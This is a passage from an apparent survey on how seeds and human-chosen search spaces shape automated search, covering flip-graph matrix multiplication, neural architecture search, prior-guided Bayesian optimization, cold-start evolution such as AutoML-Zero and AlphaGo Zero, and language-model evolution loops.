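The OpenSSL example might suggest that local rewriting never changes the algorithm. Fast multiplication is a counterexample. The school method for multiplying a₀ + a₁x by b₀ + b₁x takes four multiplications:

| Product | Goes into |
|---|---|
| a₀ × b₀ | constant term |
| a₀ × b₁ | x term |
| a₁ × b₀ | x term |
| a₁ × b₁ | x² term |

Each row has three factors: a combination of the a's, a combination of the b's, and the places where the product goes. A flip moves something between two rows that share a factor, without changing the total. The first two rows share a₀, so a flip can turn the second into a₀ × (b₀ + b₁), still in the x term. This adds an unwanted a₀ × b₀ to the x term, so the flip also subtracts the first row from that term. The same flip on the last two rows, which share a₁, turns the third into a₁ × (b₀ + b₁) and subtracts the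 fourth from the x term.

There are still four multiplications, but two rows now have the same factor, (b₀ + b₁), and the same destination. A reduction merges them into (a₀ + a₁) × (b₀ + b₁), leaving three multiplications. This is Karatsuba's algorithm. *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication* (Chen and Kauers, 2025) derives it with the same idea. The first two edits did not reduce the number of multiplications, but they made the third possible, so a search that accepted only improvements would have stayed with the school method.

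Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) introduced the technique in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*. A multiplication scheme is a list of such rows, and its rank is the number of rows. The flip graph connects each scheme to the schemes that one flip or reduction can produce from it. Every move preserves correctness, so the search, unlike STOKE's, never has to pass through incorrect programs. It applies random flips and takes a reduction when it finds one.

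For 2×2 matrices, the standard method needs eight multiplications, and Strassen's 1969 algorithm, only eight steps away in the flip graph, needs seven. For 3×3 matrices, the researchers found roughly 620,000 schemes within four flips of the standard method, none of which allowed a reduction. Yet more than 95% of random walks of up to ten million steps went from 27 multiplications down to 23, the number Julian Laderman reached in 1976, though no walk reached 22.

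Laderman's scheme would have been a poor seed for this search because no flip or reduction applies to it, so a walk that starts there can't move. Starting from the textbook method, which uses four more multiplications, leads to tens of thousands of different schemes that use as few multiplications as Laderman's.

### Starting from AlphaTensor's scheme

For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer kept a pool of up to 20,000 schemes at each rank and started new walks from random members. They worked modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. They compared their results with those of AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that had found new schemes by reinforcement learning earlier in 2022.

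| Matrices | Standard method | Walk from the standard method | AlphaTensor | Walk from AlphaTensor's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 47 | 47 | – |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 80 | 60 | 63 | – |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 97 | 96 | 95 |

On the 5×5 problem, the pooled walks from the standard method stopped at 97 multiplications, while walks from AlphaTensor's scheme reached 95 within seconds. The seeds were 29 multiplications apart and the results were two apart, so the retained seed gap is about 0.07, although the budgets weren't equal. The seed hardly mattered by that measure, but those two multiplications were the difference between missing the record and breaking it. In the 4×5 case, by contrast, the textbook seed led to a scheme with three fewer multiplications than AlphaTensor's.

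How the search uses a seed also matters. In *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) report that plain random walks from the standard 5×5 method never removed a multiplication. Reductions were available nearby, since Strassen's trick works on any 2×2 block, but the walks missed them among so many flips. Restricting the walk to a small block at first and then gradually enlarging it worked better.

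They also found that a walk can enter a region with no reductions, where more time doesn't help. To escape, they added a "plus" move, which takes two rows that share no factor and splits the second in two, so that one of the new rows shares a factor with the first. This adds one multiplication to the scheme but makes new flips possible. The search makes a plus move only after a set number of steps without a reduction. With both changes, Arai and colleagues lowered the 5×5 record modulo 2 from 95 to 94, and the record for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 76 to 73.

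Plus moves also connect the whole graph, at least modulo 2. Arai and colleagues published a proof, and *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) found and repaired a gap in it. The new proof gives an explicit route between any two schemes. The route first adds two copies of every row of the destination scheme. Modulo 2, the original scheme and one copy cancel out, so the route can then remove both and leave only the destination.

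This path builds the new algorithm beside the old one and then deletes the old one, which Schkufza and colleagues considered hopeless for STOKE. Going from one 5×5 scheme of about 95 rows to another this way means passing through a scheme of about 285 rows, and a random walk that occasionally adds one row has essentially no chance of doing that. Plus moves help in practice because much shorter detours are often enough.

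### Where the small-matrix records stand

Medley and colleagues reached 245 multiplications for 7×7 matrices modulo 2 in September 2026, three fewer than the previous record and 98 fewer than the standard method. Their program makes more than a billion steps per second on one graphics processor, about 380 times as many as the previous program of this kind on that problem. For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, Strassen's method applied twice gives 49 multiplications. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) cites an algorithm by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that needs 48 and avoids complex numbers. These counts are for fixed sizes and don't determine the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices.

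The 5×5 record has also fallen below 94. The new record and the 6×6 record both come from the method that Moosbauer and Poole introduced in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025), which searches only among schemes with a chosen symmetry. Medley and colleagues point out that this makes the graph smaller but prevents the search from reaching any scheme without that symmetry. Moosbauer and Poole gave up the guarantee that a walk can reach every scheme, but they found better schemes in the smaller graph.

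## How much of neural architecture search was decided by the human-designed search space?

Restricting the search to symmetric schemes worked for Moosbauer and Poole because good symmetric schemes existed. Neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, relies much more heavily on restrictions that people choose. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter's *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides the process into a search space, a strategy for picking designs from that space, and a method of estimating how well each design performs. The estimate usually comes from training the network and measuring its accuracy on new data, so a design's score also depends on how the network is trained, including for how long.

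Many of these searches start from random designs rather than one a person chose, so any limit that human choices place on the result must come from the search space or the evaluator.

### What the space leaves out

A space of complete networks would be too large to search, so most researchers search for a cell, which is a small block of operations, and stack copies of it in a fixed pattern. The best-known spaces of this kind come from DARTS, a method Liu and colleagues published in 2019. DARTS uses a weighted mix of all the permitted operations at each position in the cell, adjusts the weights during training, and then keeps the operation with the largest weight.

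*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes the DARTS space for language models. A cell has eight nodes in a fixed order. Each node takes its input from the cell's input or any earlier node, and applies one of four simple functions. The first node has 1 × 4 options, the second has 2 × 4, and so on up to 8 × 4 for the eighth, which makes 8! × 4^8, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. A fifth function would raise the total to 8! × 5^8, or about 15.75 billion, so leaving it out excludes 83% of the larger space before the search begins.

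The fixed layout excludes far more. In the DARTS space for images, a cell has four nodes, and each node applies one of eight operations to each of two earlier outputs, then combines the results. With 180 ways to connect the nodes and 8^8 ways to choose the operations, there are about 3 billion possible cells. The final network stacks 20 cells but uses only two different designs, so the space contains about 9 × 10^18 networks. If each of the 20 positions could have its own design, the space would contain about 4 × 10^189. Requiring cells to repeat leaves fewer than one in 10^170 of those networks.

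These counts don't show that anything valuable was lost, because most of the excluded networks may be bad. To find out how much the space contributes, one can compare the designs a search finds with random designs from the same space.

### Random designs from the same space

Early papers reported that their methods beat random search by a wide margin, but Li and Talwalkar point out that the random searches were very weak. The ENAS paper compared its method, which trains a neural network to propose designs, with a single random design. The DARTS paper used 8 random designs for language and 24 for images.

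Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and used the same search spaces and final training. One version of their random search starts training many designs and continues with only the best quarter at each stage. It tried more than 300 designs for language and more than 700 for images. The other version trains one set of weights that all designs share, so it can score thousands of random designs with little computation and pick the best.

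| Method | Language (perplexity) | Images (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better in both columns. The image task is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

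DARTS beat the old random baseline by 3.5 points of perplexity. Adding early stopping to random search cut this lead to 0.5 points, so 86% of it came from a weak baseline. On images, early stopping removed about half of the lead. Random search with shared weights did better still, but its results varied. A second run on language reached a perplexity of only 56.5, and six runs on images averaged 2.92% error. DARTS therefore kept a small lead on images, but the language results vary too much to show which method is better.

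Random search can do this well only if good designs are common in the space. A sample of 300 random designs has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one from the best 1% of the space, although early stopping may still discard it.

A hand-designed network with a different output layer outperformed every network in the table on the language task, with a lower perplexity of 54.4. No search strategy could have found that output layer, because the search could change only the cell. Li and Talwalkar expect that adding it would improve their own network too.

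Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they sampled eight random designs from the method's own space, ran the search eight times, and trained all 16 networks with the same recipe. This test is easier to pass than Li and Talwalkar's, because the search method has to beat the average random design instead of the best of several hundred.

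Even so, across the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the median relative gain in accuracy over random designs was only 0.24%. In 13 combinations, the searched designs did worse than the random ones. The results ranged from 3.4% worse to 2.9% better, and only one method, PDARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. Many of the small differences are probably noise, since each average covers only eight networks.

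*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, by Sciuto, Yu and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2019. According to Yang and colleagues, it found that experts had engineered the search spaces of DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, so well that any random design performs very well. It also recommended using random search with early stopping, averaged over several random seeds, as a baseline.

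### The recipe mattered more than the design

Yang and colleagues also measured what else changes a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Apart from the second row, these figures come from random designs in or close to the DARTS space:

| Change | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the simplest training recipe to the fullest | More than 3 |
| From random designs to designs found by search, for the best of the eight methods | 0.69 |
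| From the average to the best of 214 random designs | 0.53 |
| From a deliberately poor list of operations to the usual one | 0.18 |
| Training the same design again with another random seed | 0.13 on average, 0.39 at most |

The training recipe raised accuracy by more than four times as much as the best search did, though the fullest recipe also widened the network, so the difference isn't due to training alone. With that recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. When a paper introduces a new search method together with a new recipe, the recipe may therefore account for most of the reported gain.

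The search also had little room to improve on a random design. All 214 random designs scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Part of that range was due to chance, since training 32 designs twice with different random seeds produced two quite different rankings. Much better designs may exist among the remaining 9 × 10^18, but nothing in the sample suggests it.

Replacing the operations had little effect on performance, even though leaving out a single operation excludes many designs. The number of excluded designs is therefore a poor guide to the loss in performance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks perform well mostly because of the hand-designed structure of the cells, which every random design shares.

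### When search beats random sampling

Search strategies may still help, since DARTS kept its small lead on images and PDARTS beat the random average on every dataset. Researchers can also now test them more fairly by fixing the space and the recipe and repeating a search many times. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) makes this practical by collecting benchmarks that store or predict the accuracy of each design, so a simulated search can run on an ordinary processor without training any networks.

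*One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025) reports a clearer win for search in classifying medical tissue images. With 16 hours of GPU time per method, an evolutionary search consistently beat random search when it started from a population of dissimilar networks. It also beat the same evolutionary search started from a random population, in which each network was on average 50% similar to at least one other, so the starting population mattered even without a human design in it.

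In a more recent comparison, *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gave several search strategies the same seed network, search space and training recipe. Evolution did best on three tasks and random search on three others. The paper attributes this result to the many strong candidates in the space. It sensibly excludes the seed from the comparison, because a search that returned its seed unchanged would otherwise get credit for the seed's score.

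*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a review, likewise notes that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. The review's explanation is that performance usually depends on only a few of the choices, and random sampling tries many values of each. A search strategy should help more where good designs are rare and their scores give some clue about where to find better ones.

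### Starting from settings that worked before

Hyperparameter optimization tunes settings such as the learning rate. People often give it a starting point as well as a search space, using settings that worked on earlier problems or an expert's opinion about where good settings lie. Bayesian optimization is a common method when each trial takes a lot of time or computation.

1. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts the score of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is.
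2. It picks the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far.
3. It runs that trial and adds the result to the data.

The model needs a few initial trials before it can predict anything, and these are the natural place for a seed. In *Initializing Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization via Meta-Learning*, Feurer, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) filled them with settings that had worked on other datasets. For each of 57 datasets, they ranked the other 56 by similarity, using 46 measurements such as the number of classes. The search then began with the best known settings from the most similar datasets, typically 20 of them. They had already computed the error of every setting on every dataset, so they could run each search ten times by looking up the results.

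The warm start's advantage lasted longer in the larger of the two search spaces. In the smaller space, which had 399 combinations of two settings, a cold-started search caught up after about ten trials. The larger space had 1,623 combinations of ten settings, including the choice of learning algorithm. After 50 trials there, the warm-started search was still significantly better than the same search from a cold start on 35% of the datasets and worse on 7%. The cold-started search beat random search on only 20% of the datasets, so good starting points helped more than the model guiding the search did.

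Feurer and colleagues report the best of 40 variants of their seeding method, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works. Seeds from similar problems can also make results worse, as they did on a dataset of hepatitis patients.

A seed's location can matter more than its score, as in the toy problem at the start. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel Surrogates* (2021), a warm-started search always beat the same search from evenly spread starting points, although the warm-start settings themselves weren't always better. The paper suggests that those settings were close enough to the best one for later trials to find it.

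### Giving the search an expert's opinion

An expert can also state a belief about the whole space. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, ask the user for a prior, a probability distribution over where the best setting lies. At trial n, the method multiplies the expected improvement of each setting x by

π(x)^(β/n),

where π(x) is the setting's probability under the prior, and β reflects how much the user trusts it. As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and the prior loses its influence.

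Suppose β is 10 and the prior makes one setting 100 times less likely than another. The search will choose the unlikely setting only if its expected improvement is larger by at least this factor:

| Trial | Required factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 |

If the prior's highest value is also 100 times its lowest, the same factor limits how much the prior can worsen the method's worst-case guarantee. The factor approaches 1, so even a wrong prior does no lasting harm. Like Rudolph's theorem on genetic algorithms, however, this result concerns the long run, and a real search may end well before that.

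A good prior can save a lot of time. On one image-classification task, Hvarfner and colleagues centred the prior on the public default settings, which came from earlier tuning. By the fourth trial, their method had passed the accuracy that ordinary Bayesian optimization reached after 50 trials.

Supplying a single good starting setting was less effective. In another set of tests, the control was ordinary Bayesian optimization that also tried the prior's most likely setting at the start. It often improved little on its initial trials, because nothing kept its search near that setting.

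### Recovering from a bad prior

Hvarfner and colleagues also tested a bad prior, a narrow one centered on the worst combination of settings they could find. They made 20 runs of 100 trials on each of three problems, which had two, six and eight settings. By the end, their method was about as close to the best possible score as the control was. A larger β helped when the prior was good but slowed recovery when it was bad.

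*Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum* (Souza, Nardi and colleagues, 2020) shows how such a recovery happens, using an earlier method on a problem with one setting. The prior pointed towards a local optimum, so the search went there first. After several trials, the model's predictions ruled out a better solution there, and the search moved to regions where the predictions were still uncertain. It found the best solution within 20 trials.

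In these tests, a search given a bad prior counted as recovered once it caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimization, even if it still trailed a search given a good prior. With good priors, Hvarfner and colleagues' method stayed up to ten times closer to the best possible score than the control throughout the 100 trials, so the choice of prior still mattered at the end. A budget of 100 trials is also generous, since Hvarfner and colleagues note that deep-learning researchers typically run fewer than 50 full trainings.

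Recovery from a misleading prior also depends on the method. *Incorporating Expert Prior Knowledge into Experimental Design via Posterior Sampling* (2020) presents a method in which enough data will override a misleading prior, but an extremely misleading one still does harm. Souza and colleagues point out that the prior in that method never fades.

Another defence is to check the advice before using it. Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, let users add new priors during a run. Their system uses its model to compare the region a prior recommends with the region around the best setting found so far, and rejects the prior if the recommended region looks too unpromising. A strict threshold also rejects some good advice, so they suggest warning users and letting them overrule the system.

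In the newest test, *HapBO* (2026) used deliberately bad advice in ordinary language to direct several methods towards the worst known setting for each task. Its own method fell behind at first, then moved back towards the results of searches without a prior. It recovered better than all but one of the competing methods.

### What no amount of searching can undo

Hvarfner and colleagues require the prior to give every setting a nonzero probability, and recovery from a misleading prior depends on this. Excluding a setting from the search space is like giving it a probability of zero. Zero raised to the power β/n is still zero at every trial, so the search can never return to that setting, whatever the results. Hvarfner, Souza and their colleagues warn that users who narrow the search space by hand may miss important regions.

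A cell-based space also excludes every network whose layout differs from the one a person chose. The search can start from random designs and run indefinitely, but the result will still have that layout. Comparing runs from different starting points wouldn't reveal this limit, because they would all end with similar scores and the starting point would seem not to matter. Similarly, Gideoni and colleagues' three methods all stopped at the same bound until the researchers reformulated the problem.

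The remedy is to change the search space, but a wider space is harder to search. AutoML-Zero, for example, builds learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and most random combinations of these operations are useless. Yang and colleagues still recommend spaces that can produce bad networks as well as good ones. They argue that a space that guarantees decent results limits the search to what experts already know, and so rules out the most innovative designs.

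## Can a search that starts from nothing match one that starts from a human design?

When a search space is so wide that most random candidates are useless, a search needs either a human design to start from or a way to build a good solution from nothing. Several teams have tried starting from nothing, and two of them also ran the same search from a human design.

### Starting from a single layer

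In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) deliberately chose a poor starting point so that they couldn't rig the result. Each run began with 1,000 networks that had one layer and no convolutions, the filters that image-recognition networks use to detect local patterns. A computer repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and added a mutated copy of the other. The copy kept its parent's trained weights wherever the layers still matched, and trained further on CIFAR-10.

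The mutations included adding or removing a convolution, adding a connection that skips layers, and changing the learning rate. The researchers chose them to resemble the changes a person makes when improving a network, so human knowledge entered the search through the mutations instead of the starting network.

Five runs of the evolutionary search averaged 94.1% accuracy, and the best reached 94.6%. A control that picked survivors at random reached 87.3%. The best evolved network beat ResNet, a human design that scored 93.4%, but it made about a third more errors than a wider version of ResNet, which had scored 96.0%. The search could have built that wider network but didn't find it.

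More time alone would probably not have closed this gap, because the populations stopped improving at local optima of different quality. In smaller tests, larger populations reached better optima. Temporarily raising the mutation rate or resetting all the weights let trapped populations escape. The researchers never seeded a run with a human network, so the poor start may not be what limited the search.

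### Starting from an empty program

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) also removed the ready-made layers. Each candidate is a program with three functions: Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after seeing the correct answer. All three normally start empty, and mutations add, remove or change instructions. The 65 available operations are ones people typically learn by the end of high school, and they exclude derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

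Good programs are rare in this space. On linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard method, even after the researchers had fixed the program's length and removed every unnecessary operation. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

The researchers then tested whether evolution could rediscover a neural network. They labeled data using a small network with random weights, and searched for a program that reproduced the labels. When they used only one such network, evolution produced a program with the same structure and with the network's weights written in as constants. Fixed constants no longer worked when they used many networks, for example 100, and evolution then found backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight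 should change.

The setup made that search much easier. A neural network had produced the labels, the program's length matched that of a known solution, and the search could use only the operations that such a network needs.

A second experiment removed these aids and searched for programs that distinguish two kinds of CIFAR-10 image. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a human-designed network with two layers. The best program scored 84.1%, compared with 82.2% for the network. It used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, such as adding noise to the input, rescaling gradients to a fixed length, and combining the weights from all training steps.

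The human baseline was weak, though. Real and colleagues' 2017 networks were more accurate at distinguishing all ten CIFAR-10 categories than this program was at distinguishing two. The program could not use convolutions because the search space can't express them. People had also written the training loop, which processed one example at a time and so ruled out techniques that work on batches.

In a third experiment, the researchers started from the neural network that evolution had already rediscovered, to save time. When they allowed only 10 passes through the training data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls during training. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. Both sets of runs started from the same network, so the difference in what evolved came from the training limit.

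### The same search from both starts

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) makes the most direct comparison. It describes a search for an improved version of the Transformer, the human-designed network behind modern language models, with candidates scored on English–German translation. The search was run three times with the Transformer in the initial population and three times with random designs, trying about 6,000 candidates each time.

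| Network | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best from searches seeded with the Transformer | 4.50 ± 0.01 |
| The Transformer itself | 4.75 ± 0.01 |
| Best from searches with a random start | 5.23 ± 0.19 |

The search that started at random used its whole budget and still produced a worse design than the human one. Humans had influenced even this search, because the researchers chose the number of blocks in the search space so that the Transformer would fit exactly.

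A larger search, seeded with the Transformer, produced the Evolved Transformer. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000. The search added wide convolutions in parallel branches to the lower part of each block but left the upper part almost unchanged. The Evolved Transformer improved on the original by 0.7 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality, in a model with 7 million parameters, but by only 0.2 points in the largest model.

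*Primer* (2021) searched a more open space, where 78% of random programs of the same length as the Transformer's failed numerically within five minutes of training. The paper calls that space "infeasible to search without strong initialization".

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared the two starts on algorithms that learn from rewards. Their human seed was DQN, which trains a network to predict Q, the total future reward of an action. Training minimizes a loss, which for DQN is

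δ² = (Q − target)²,

where the target is the immediate reward plus a discounted prediction of the rewards that follow.

When the search started from random formulas and used two simple control tasks, it rediscovered exactly the DQN loss. With only one task, it found a version without the discount. On a set of five tasks, starting from DQN led to 40% higher final training performance than starting from random formulas. Performance was still rising when the runs ended, so the search from random formulas may only have needed more time.

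One product of the DQN start was DQNReg, whose loss is

δ² + 0.1 × Q.

The added term lowers predictions, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate rewards. The best algorithms from that experiment all had this form, with different constants. On the Atari game Road Runner, DQNReg scored 65,516, against a published 39,544 for DQN, although the search had used no Atari games. The warm start had to add only one term to improve on DQN's loss, which the cold start had to find first.

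Newer work still starts from human algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to make the changes and reports a median gain of 39.8% across 17 tasks over its own version of SAC, another human-designed method.

### How far Lion moved from AdamW

AdamW is a widely used algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better one among programs built from 45 mathematical functions. The best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW, so they filled the search's initial population with copies of AdamW.

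The researchers first ran five searches from AdamW, because chance could lead each to a different local optimum. When progress stalled after about 300,000 programs, they restarted from the best program so far, which improved the score further. The whole process took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. As a control, they ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants. It did significantly worse even with four times as much computation, so the gain didn't come just from hyperparameter tuning.

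For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Ignoring a few details, it moves the weight in proportion to

m / √v.

Like AdamW, the discovered program kept two averages and divided by a square root, but it divided the gradient average m by √(m²) instead of √v. The result is always +1 or −1, so only the sign of m matters. If two weights have m = 0.02 and m = −0.001, with √v = 0.04 and √v = 0.01, AdamW's steps are in the ratio 0.5 to −0.1, while the discovered program's are in the ratio 1 to −1. The code still resembled AdamW, but it no longer adapted the step size to each weight.

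The researchers then simplified the program by hand, removing functions that made no difference and merging the two averages into one. The result, Lion, needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average instead of two.

Neutral changes may have helped the search reach this result. By the end of a run, about 70% of a program's statements had no effect on its output. Chen and colleagues allowed such statements because each mutation could alter only one statement, so a larger change had to build up in inactive code first. Similarly, in Wegener's example, a search has to accept equally good solutions to reach the best one.

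Lion was a different algorithm from its seed, but it resembled signSGD, a human-designed optimizer that had already used the sign of the gradient, with a different rule for updating the average. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that produced sign-based updates, though the resulting optimizer kept some of Adam's terms.

Lion's early advantage has mostly disappeared in later tests on language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers with equal care. Lion and the others that treat each weight separately were about as fast as AdamW. The fastest were human designs such as Muon and Soap, which multiply gradients by matrices. They trained small models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, but 1.2-billion-parameter models only about 1.1 times as fast. In *LionMuon* (2026),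 tuned runs of a small language model ended with losses (lower is better) of 3.567 for Lion, 3.548 for AdamW and 3.528 for Muon.

Wen and colleagues trace these faster methods to earlier work such as Shampoo, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed for algorithms of that kind. The AdamW seed therefore does not explain why the search missed them. Chen and colleagues also never ran evolution from a random population, and sampling random programs is a much weaker test of a cold start.

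### Why AlphaGo Zero could discard human games

The strongest evidence for discarding human material comes from the board game Go. The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games before improving through play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which starts with random network weights and repeats four steps.

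1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a stronger move than the network would alone.
3. The program plays both sides of a game with the moves that the search selects.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game.

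After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

The experiments don't quite establish that explanation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict human moves. It was better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. However, they didn't train the human-trained network further through self-play, so the experiment compares imitation with self-play and doesn't show whether self-play works better from scratch or from a human start.

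AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the same learning algorithm and network architecture but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. But Master also used handcrafted inputs and fast simulated games to judge positions, so the human start may not have caused its defeat. Still, the match shows that a program can reach superhuman strength without human games.

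Two features of Go made this possible. First, the rules determine exactly what position follows each move, so the program had a perfect simulator. It could look ahead without error and play 4.9 million practice games in three days. Second, the rules give an exact result at the end of every game, so no one has to judge whether the play was good.

Self-play lets a program learn from a very bad start. A program that plays random moves would lose every game against a champion and learn almost nothing from the results. Against an equally bad opponent, it wins about half the time, so even the first games help show which moves are better. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the program, so the games remain informative. Each update is also calculated to improve play, whereas an evolutionary search depends on random mutations that happen to help.

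AlphaGo Zero still relied on some human knowledge. Its designers supplied the rules, a network suited to the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The network's architecture came from research on image recognition.

### When a cold start only costs time

The cold starts differed enormously in how much they could try:

| Search | Starting point | Search space | Scale | Result |
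|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | One-layer networks | Networks of any depth | 250 parallel workers for a few days per run | Below the best human design in the space |
| AutoML-Zero, image task | Empty programs | Programs using up to 65 basic operations | 10,000 processes for about five days | Above a simple human-designed network |
| Evolved Transformer, random start | Random networks | About 10^116 designs | 6,000 candidates on 200 chips | Below the Transformer |
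| Reward-learning algorithms, random start | Random formulas | Formulas with up to 20 operations | About 20,000 candidates on 300 processors in three days | Matched DQN's loss on two easy tasks |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | Weights of one fixed network | 4.9 million games in three days | Far above the earlier champion program |

Starting from nothing is likely to make a search slower but its result no worse if small improvements are possible from the beginning and the search can test enough candidates. AutoML-Zero met the second condition by testing at least 2,000 programs per second on each processor core. One core could therefore sample 10 million programs, enough to expect one good linear-regression program, in less than an hour and a half. The translation-network search by So, Liang and Le needed about an hour on one chip for just the first test of a network. If good networks were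 equally rare, random sampling on their 200 chips would take almost six years to find one. Evolution should need fewer trials than random sampling, but 6,000 were not enough.

In other cases, a search that starts from nothing may never match one that starts from a human design. The image-classifier populations got stuck at local optima, where the same search could have continued indefinitely without improving. If most random programs crash, as in *Primer*, the search has little information about which one to improve.

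Final scores alone don't show whether a search was slow or stuck. Co-Reyes and colleagues' scores were still rising at the end, so the random start might have caught up. The published comparison for the Evolved Transformer gives only the final results of the random starts, so it shows that a human seed helped on that budget, but not that one would always be necessary.

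## What happens when the seed program is changed in evolution by language models?

When a language model proposes the changes, a search from a cold start, with no human solution as its seed, can still end at a human design. AutoML-Zero's empty programs contained no knowledge, but a language model has already learned from textbooks, papers and public code. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) started one search from a scheduler that puts database transactions in random order, and the search arrived at the best published algorithm for the task. They suspect that during training, the model had seen the paper describing that algorithm.

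Since late 2025, five groups have each run the same language-model search from different seeds. One of the papers, *RLDISCOVER*, does not name its model. The other four groups used models that are small or at least a year old, so the strongest current models may depend on the seed to a different degree.

### How the loop uses its seed

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve use the same basic loop. FunSearch evolves one function inside an otherwise fixed program, while AlphaEvolve can change larger programs.

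1. A person writes a seed program, an evaluator and a description of the task. The loop scores the seed and stores it.
2. The loop picks a stored program as the parent, usually one with a high score but sometimes a random one.
3. It builds a prompt from the task description, the parent's code and score, and often a few other stored programs.
4. The language model proposes an edit, which may replace a few lines or the whole program.
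5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
6. The loop stores the result and goes back to step 2. When the budget runs out, it returns the best program.

AlphaEvolve stores its programs with a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts them into categories, for example by length, and keeps the best in each. A low-scoring program can therefore survive if it is unlike the others. AlphaEvolve also uses islands, which are populations that evolve mostly separately and occasionally exchange programs. An island gives an unusual approach time to improve before it has to compete with the best programs elsewhere. If all the islands start from the same seed, though, they differ at first only by chance.

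The seed program affects the result in two ways. Its code appears in the first prompts, so the first new programs are edits of it. The search also never discards the best program it has found, so the final score on the search's own tests can't be lower than the seed's.

### Five seeds and no seed

The network-control study by Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also included two kinds of search without a seed. These had the same budget of 64 proposals and used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Prompting alone asked for 64 independent programs and kept the best. Evolution from scratch spent 16 proposals on programs written from the task description, then made 12 rounds of four edits, choosing parents from the four best programs so far. A seeded search did the same but added the seed to the first 16 programs. Over ten runs of each kind, the winners scored as follows on the 200 fresh cases:

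| Starting point | Mean score on fresh cases | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompting alone | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| None, evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Crude threshold rule | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Program from prompting alone | 0.436 | 0.104 |
| Compact greedy rule | 0.608 | 0.081 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| Champion of an earlier evolution | 0.712 | 0.007 |

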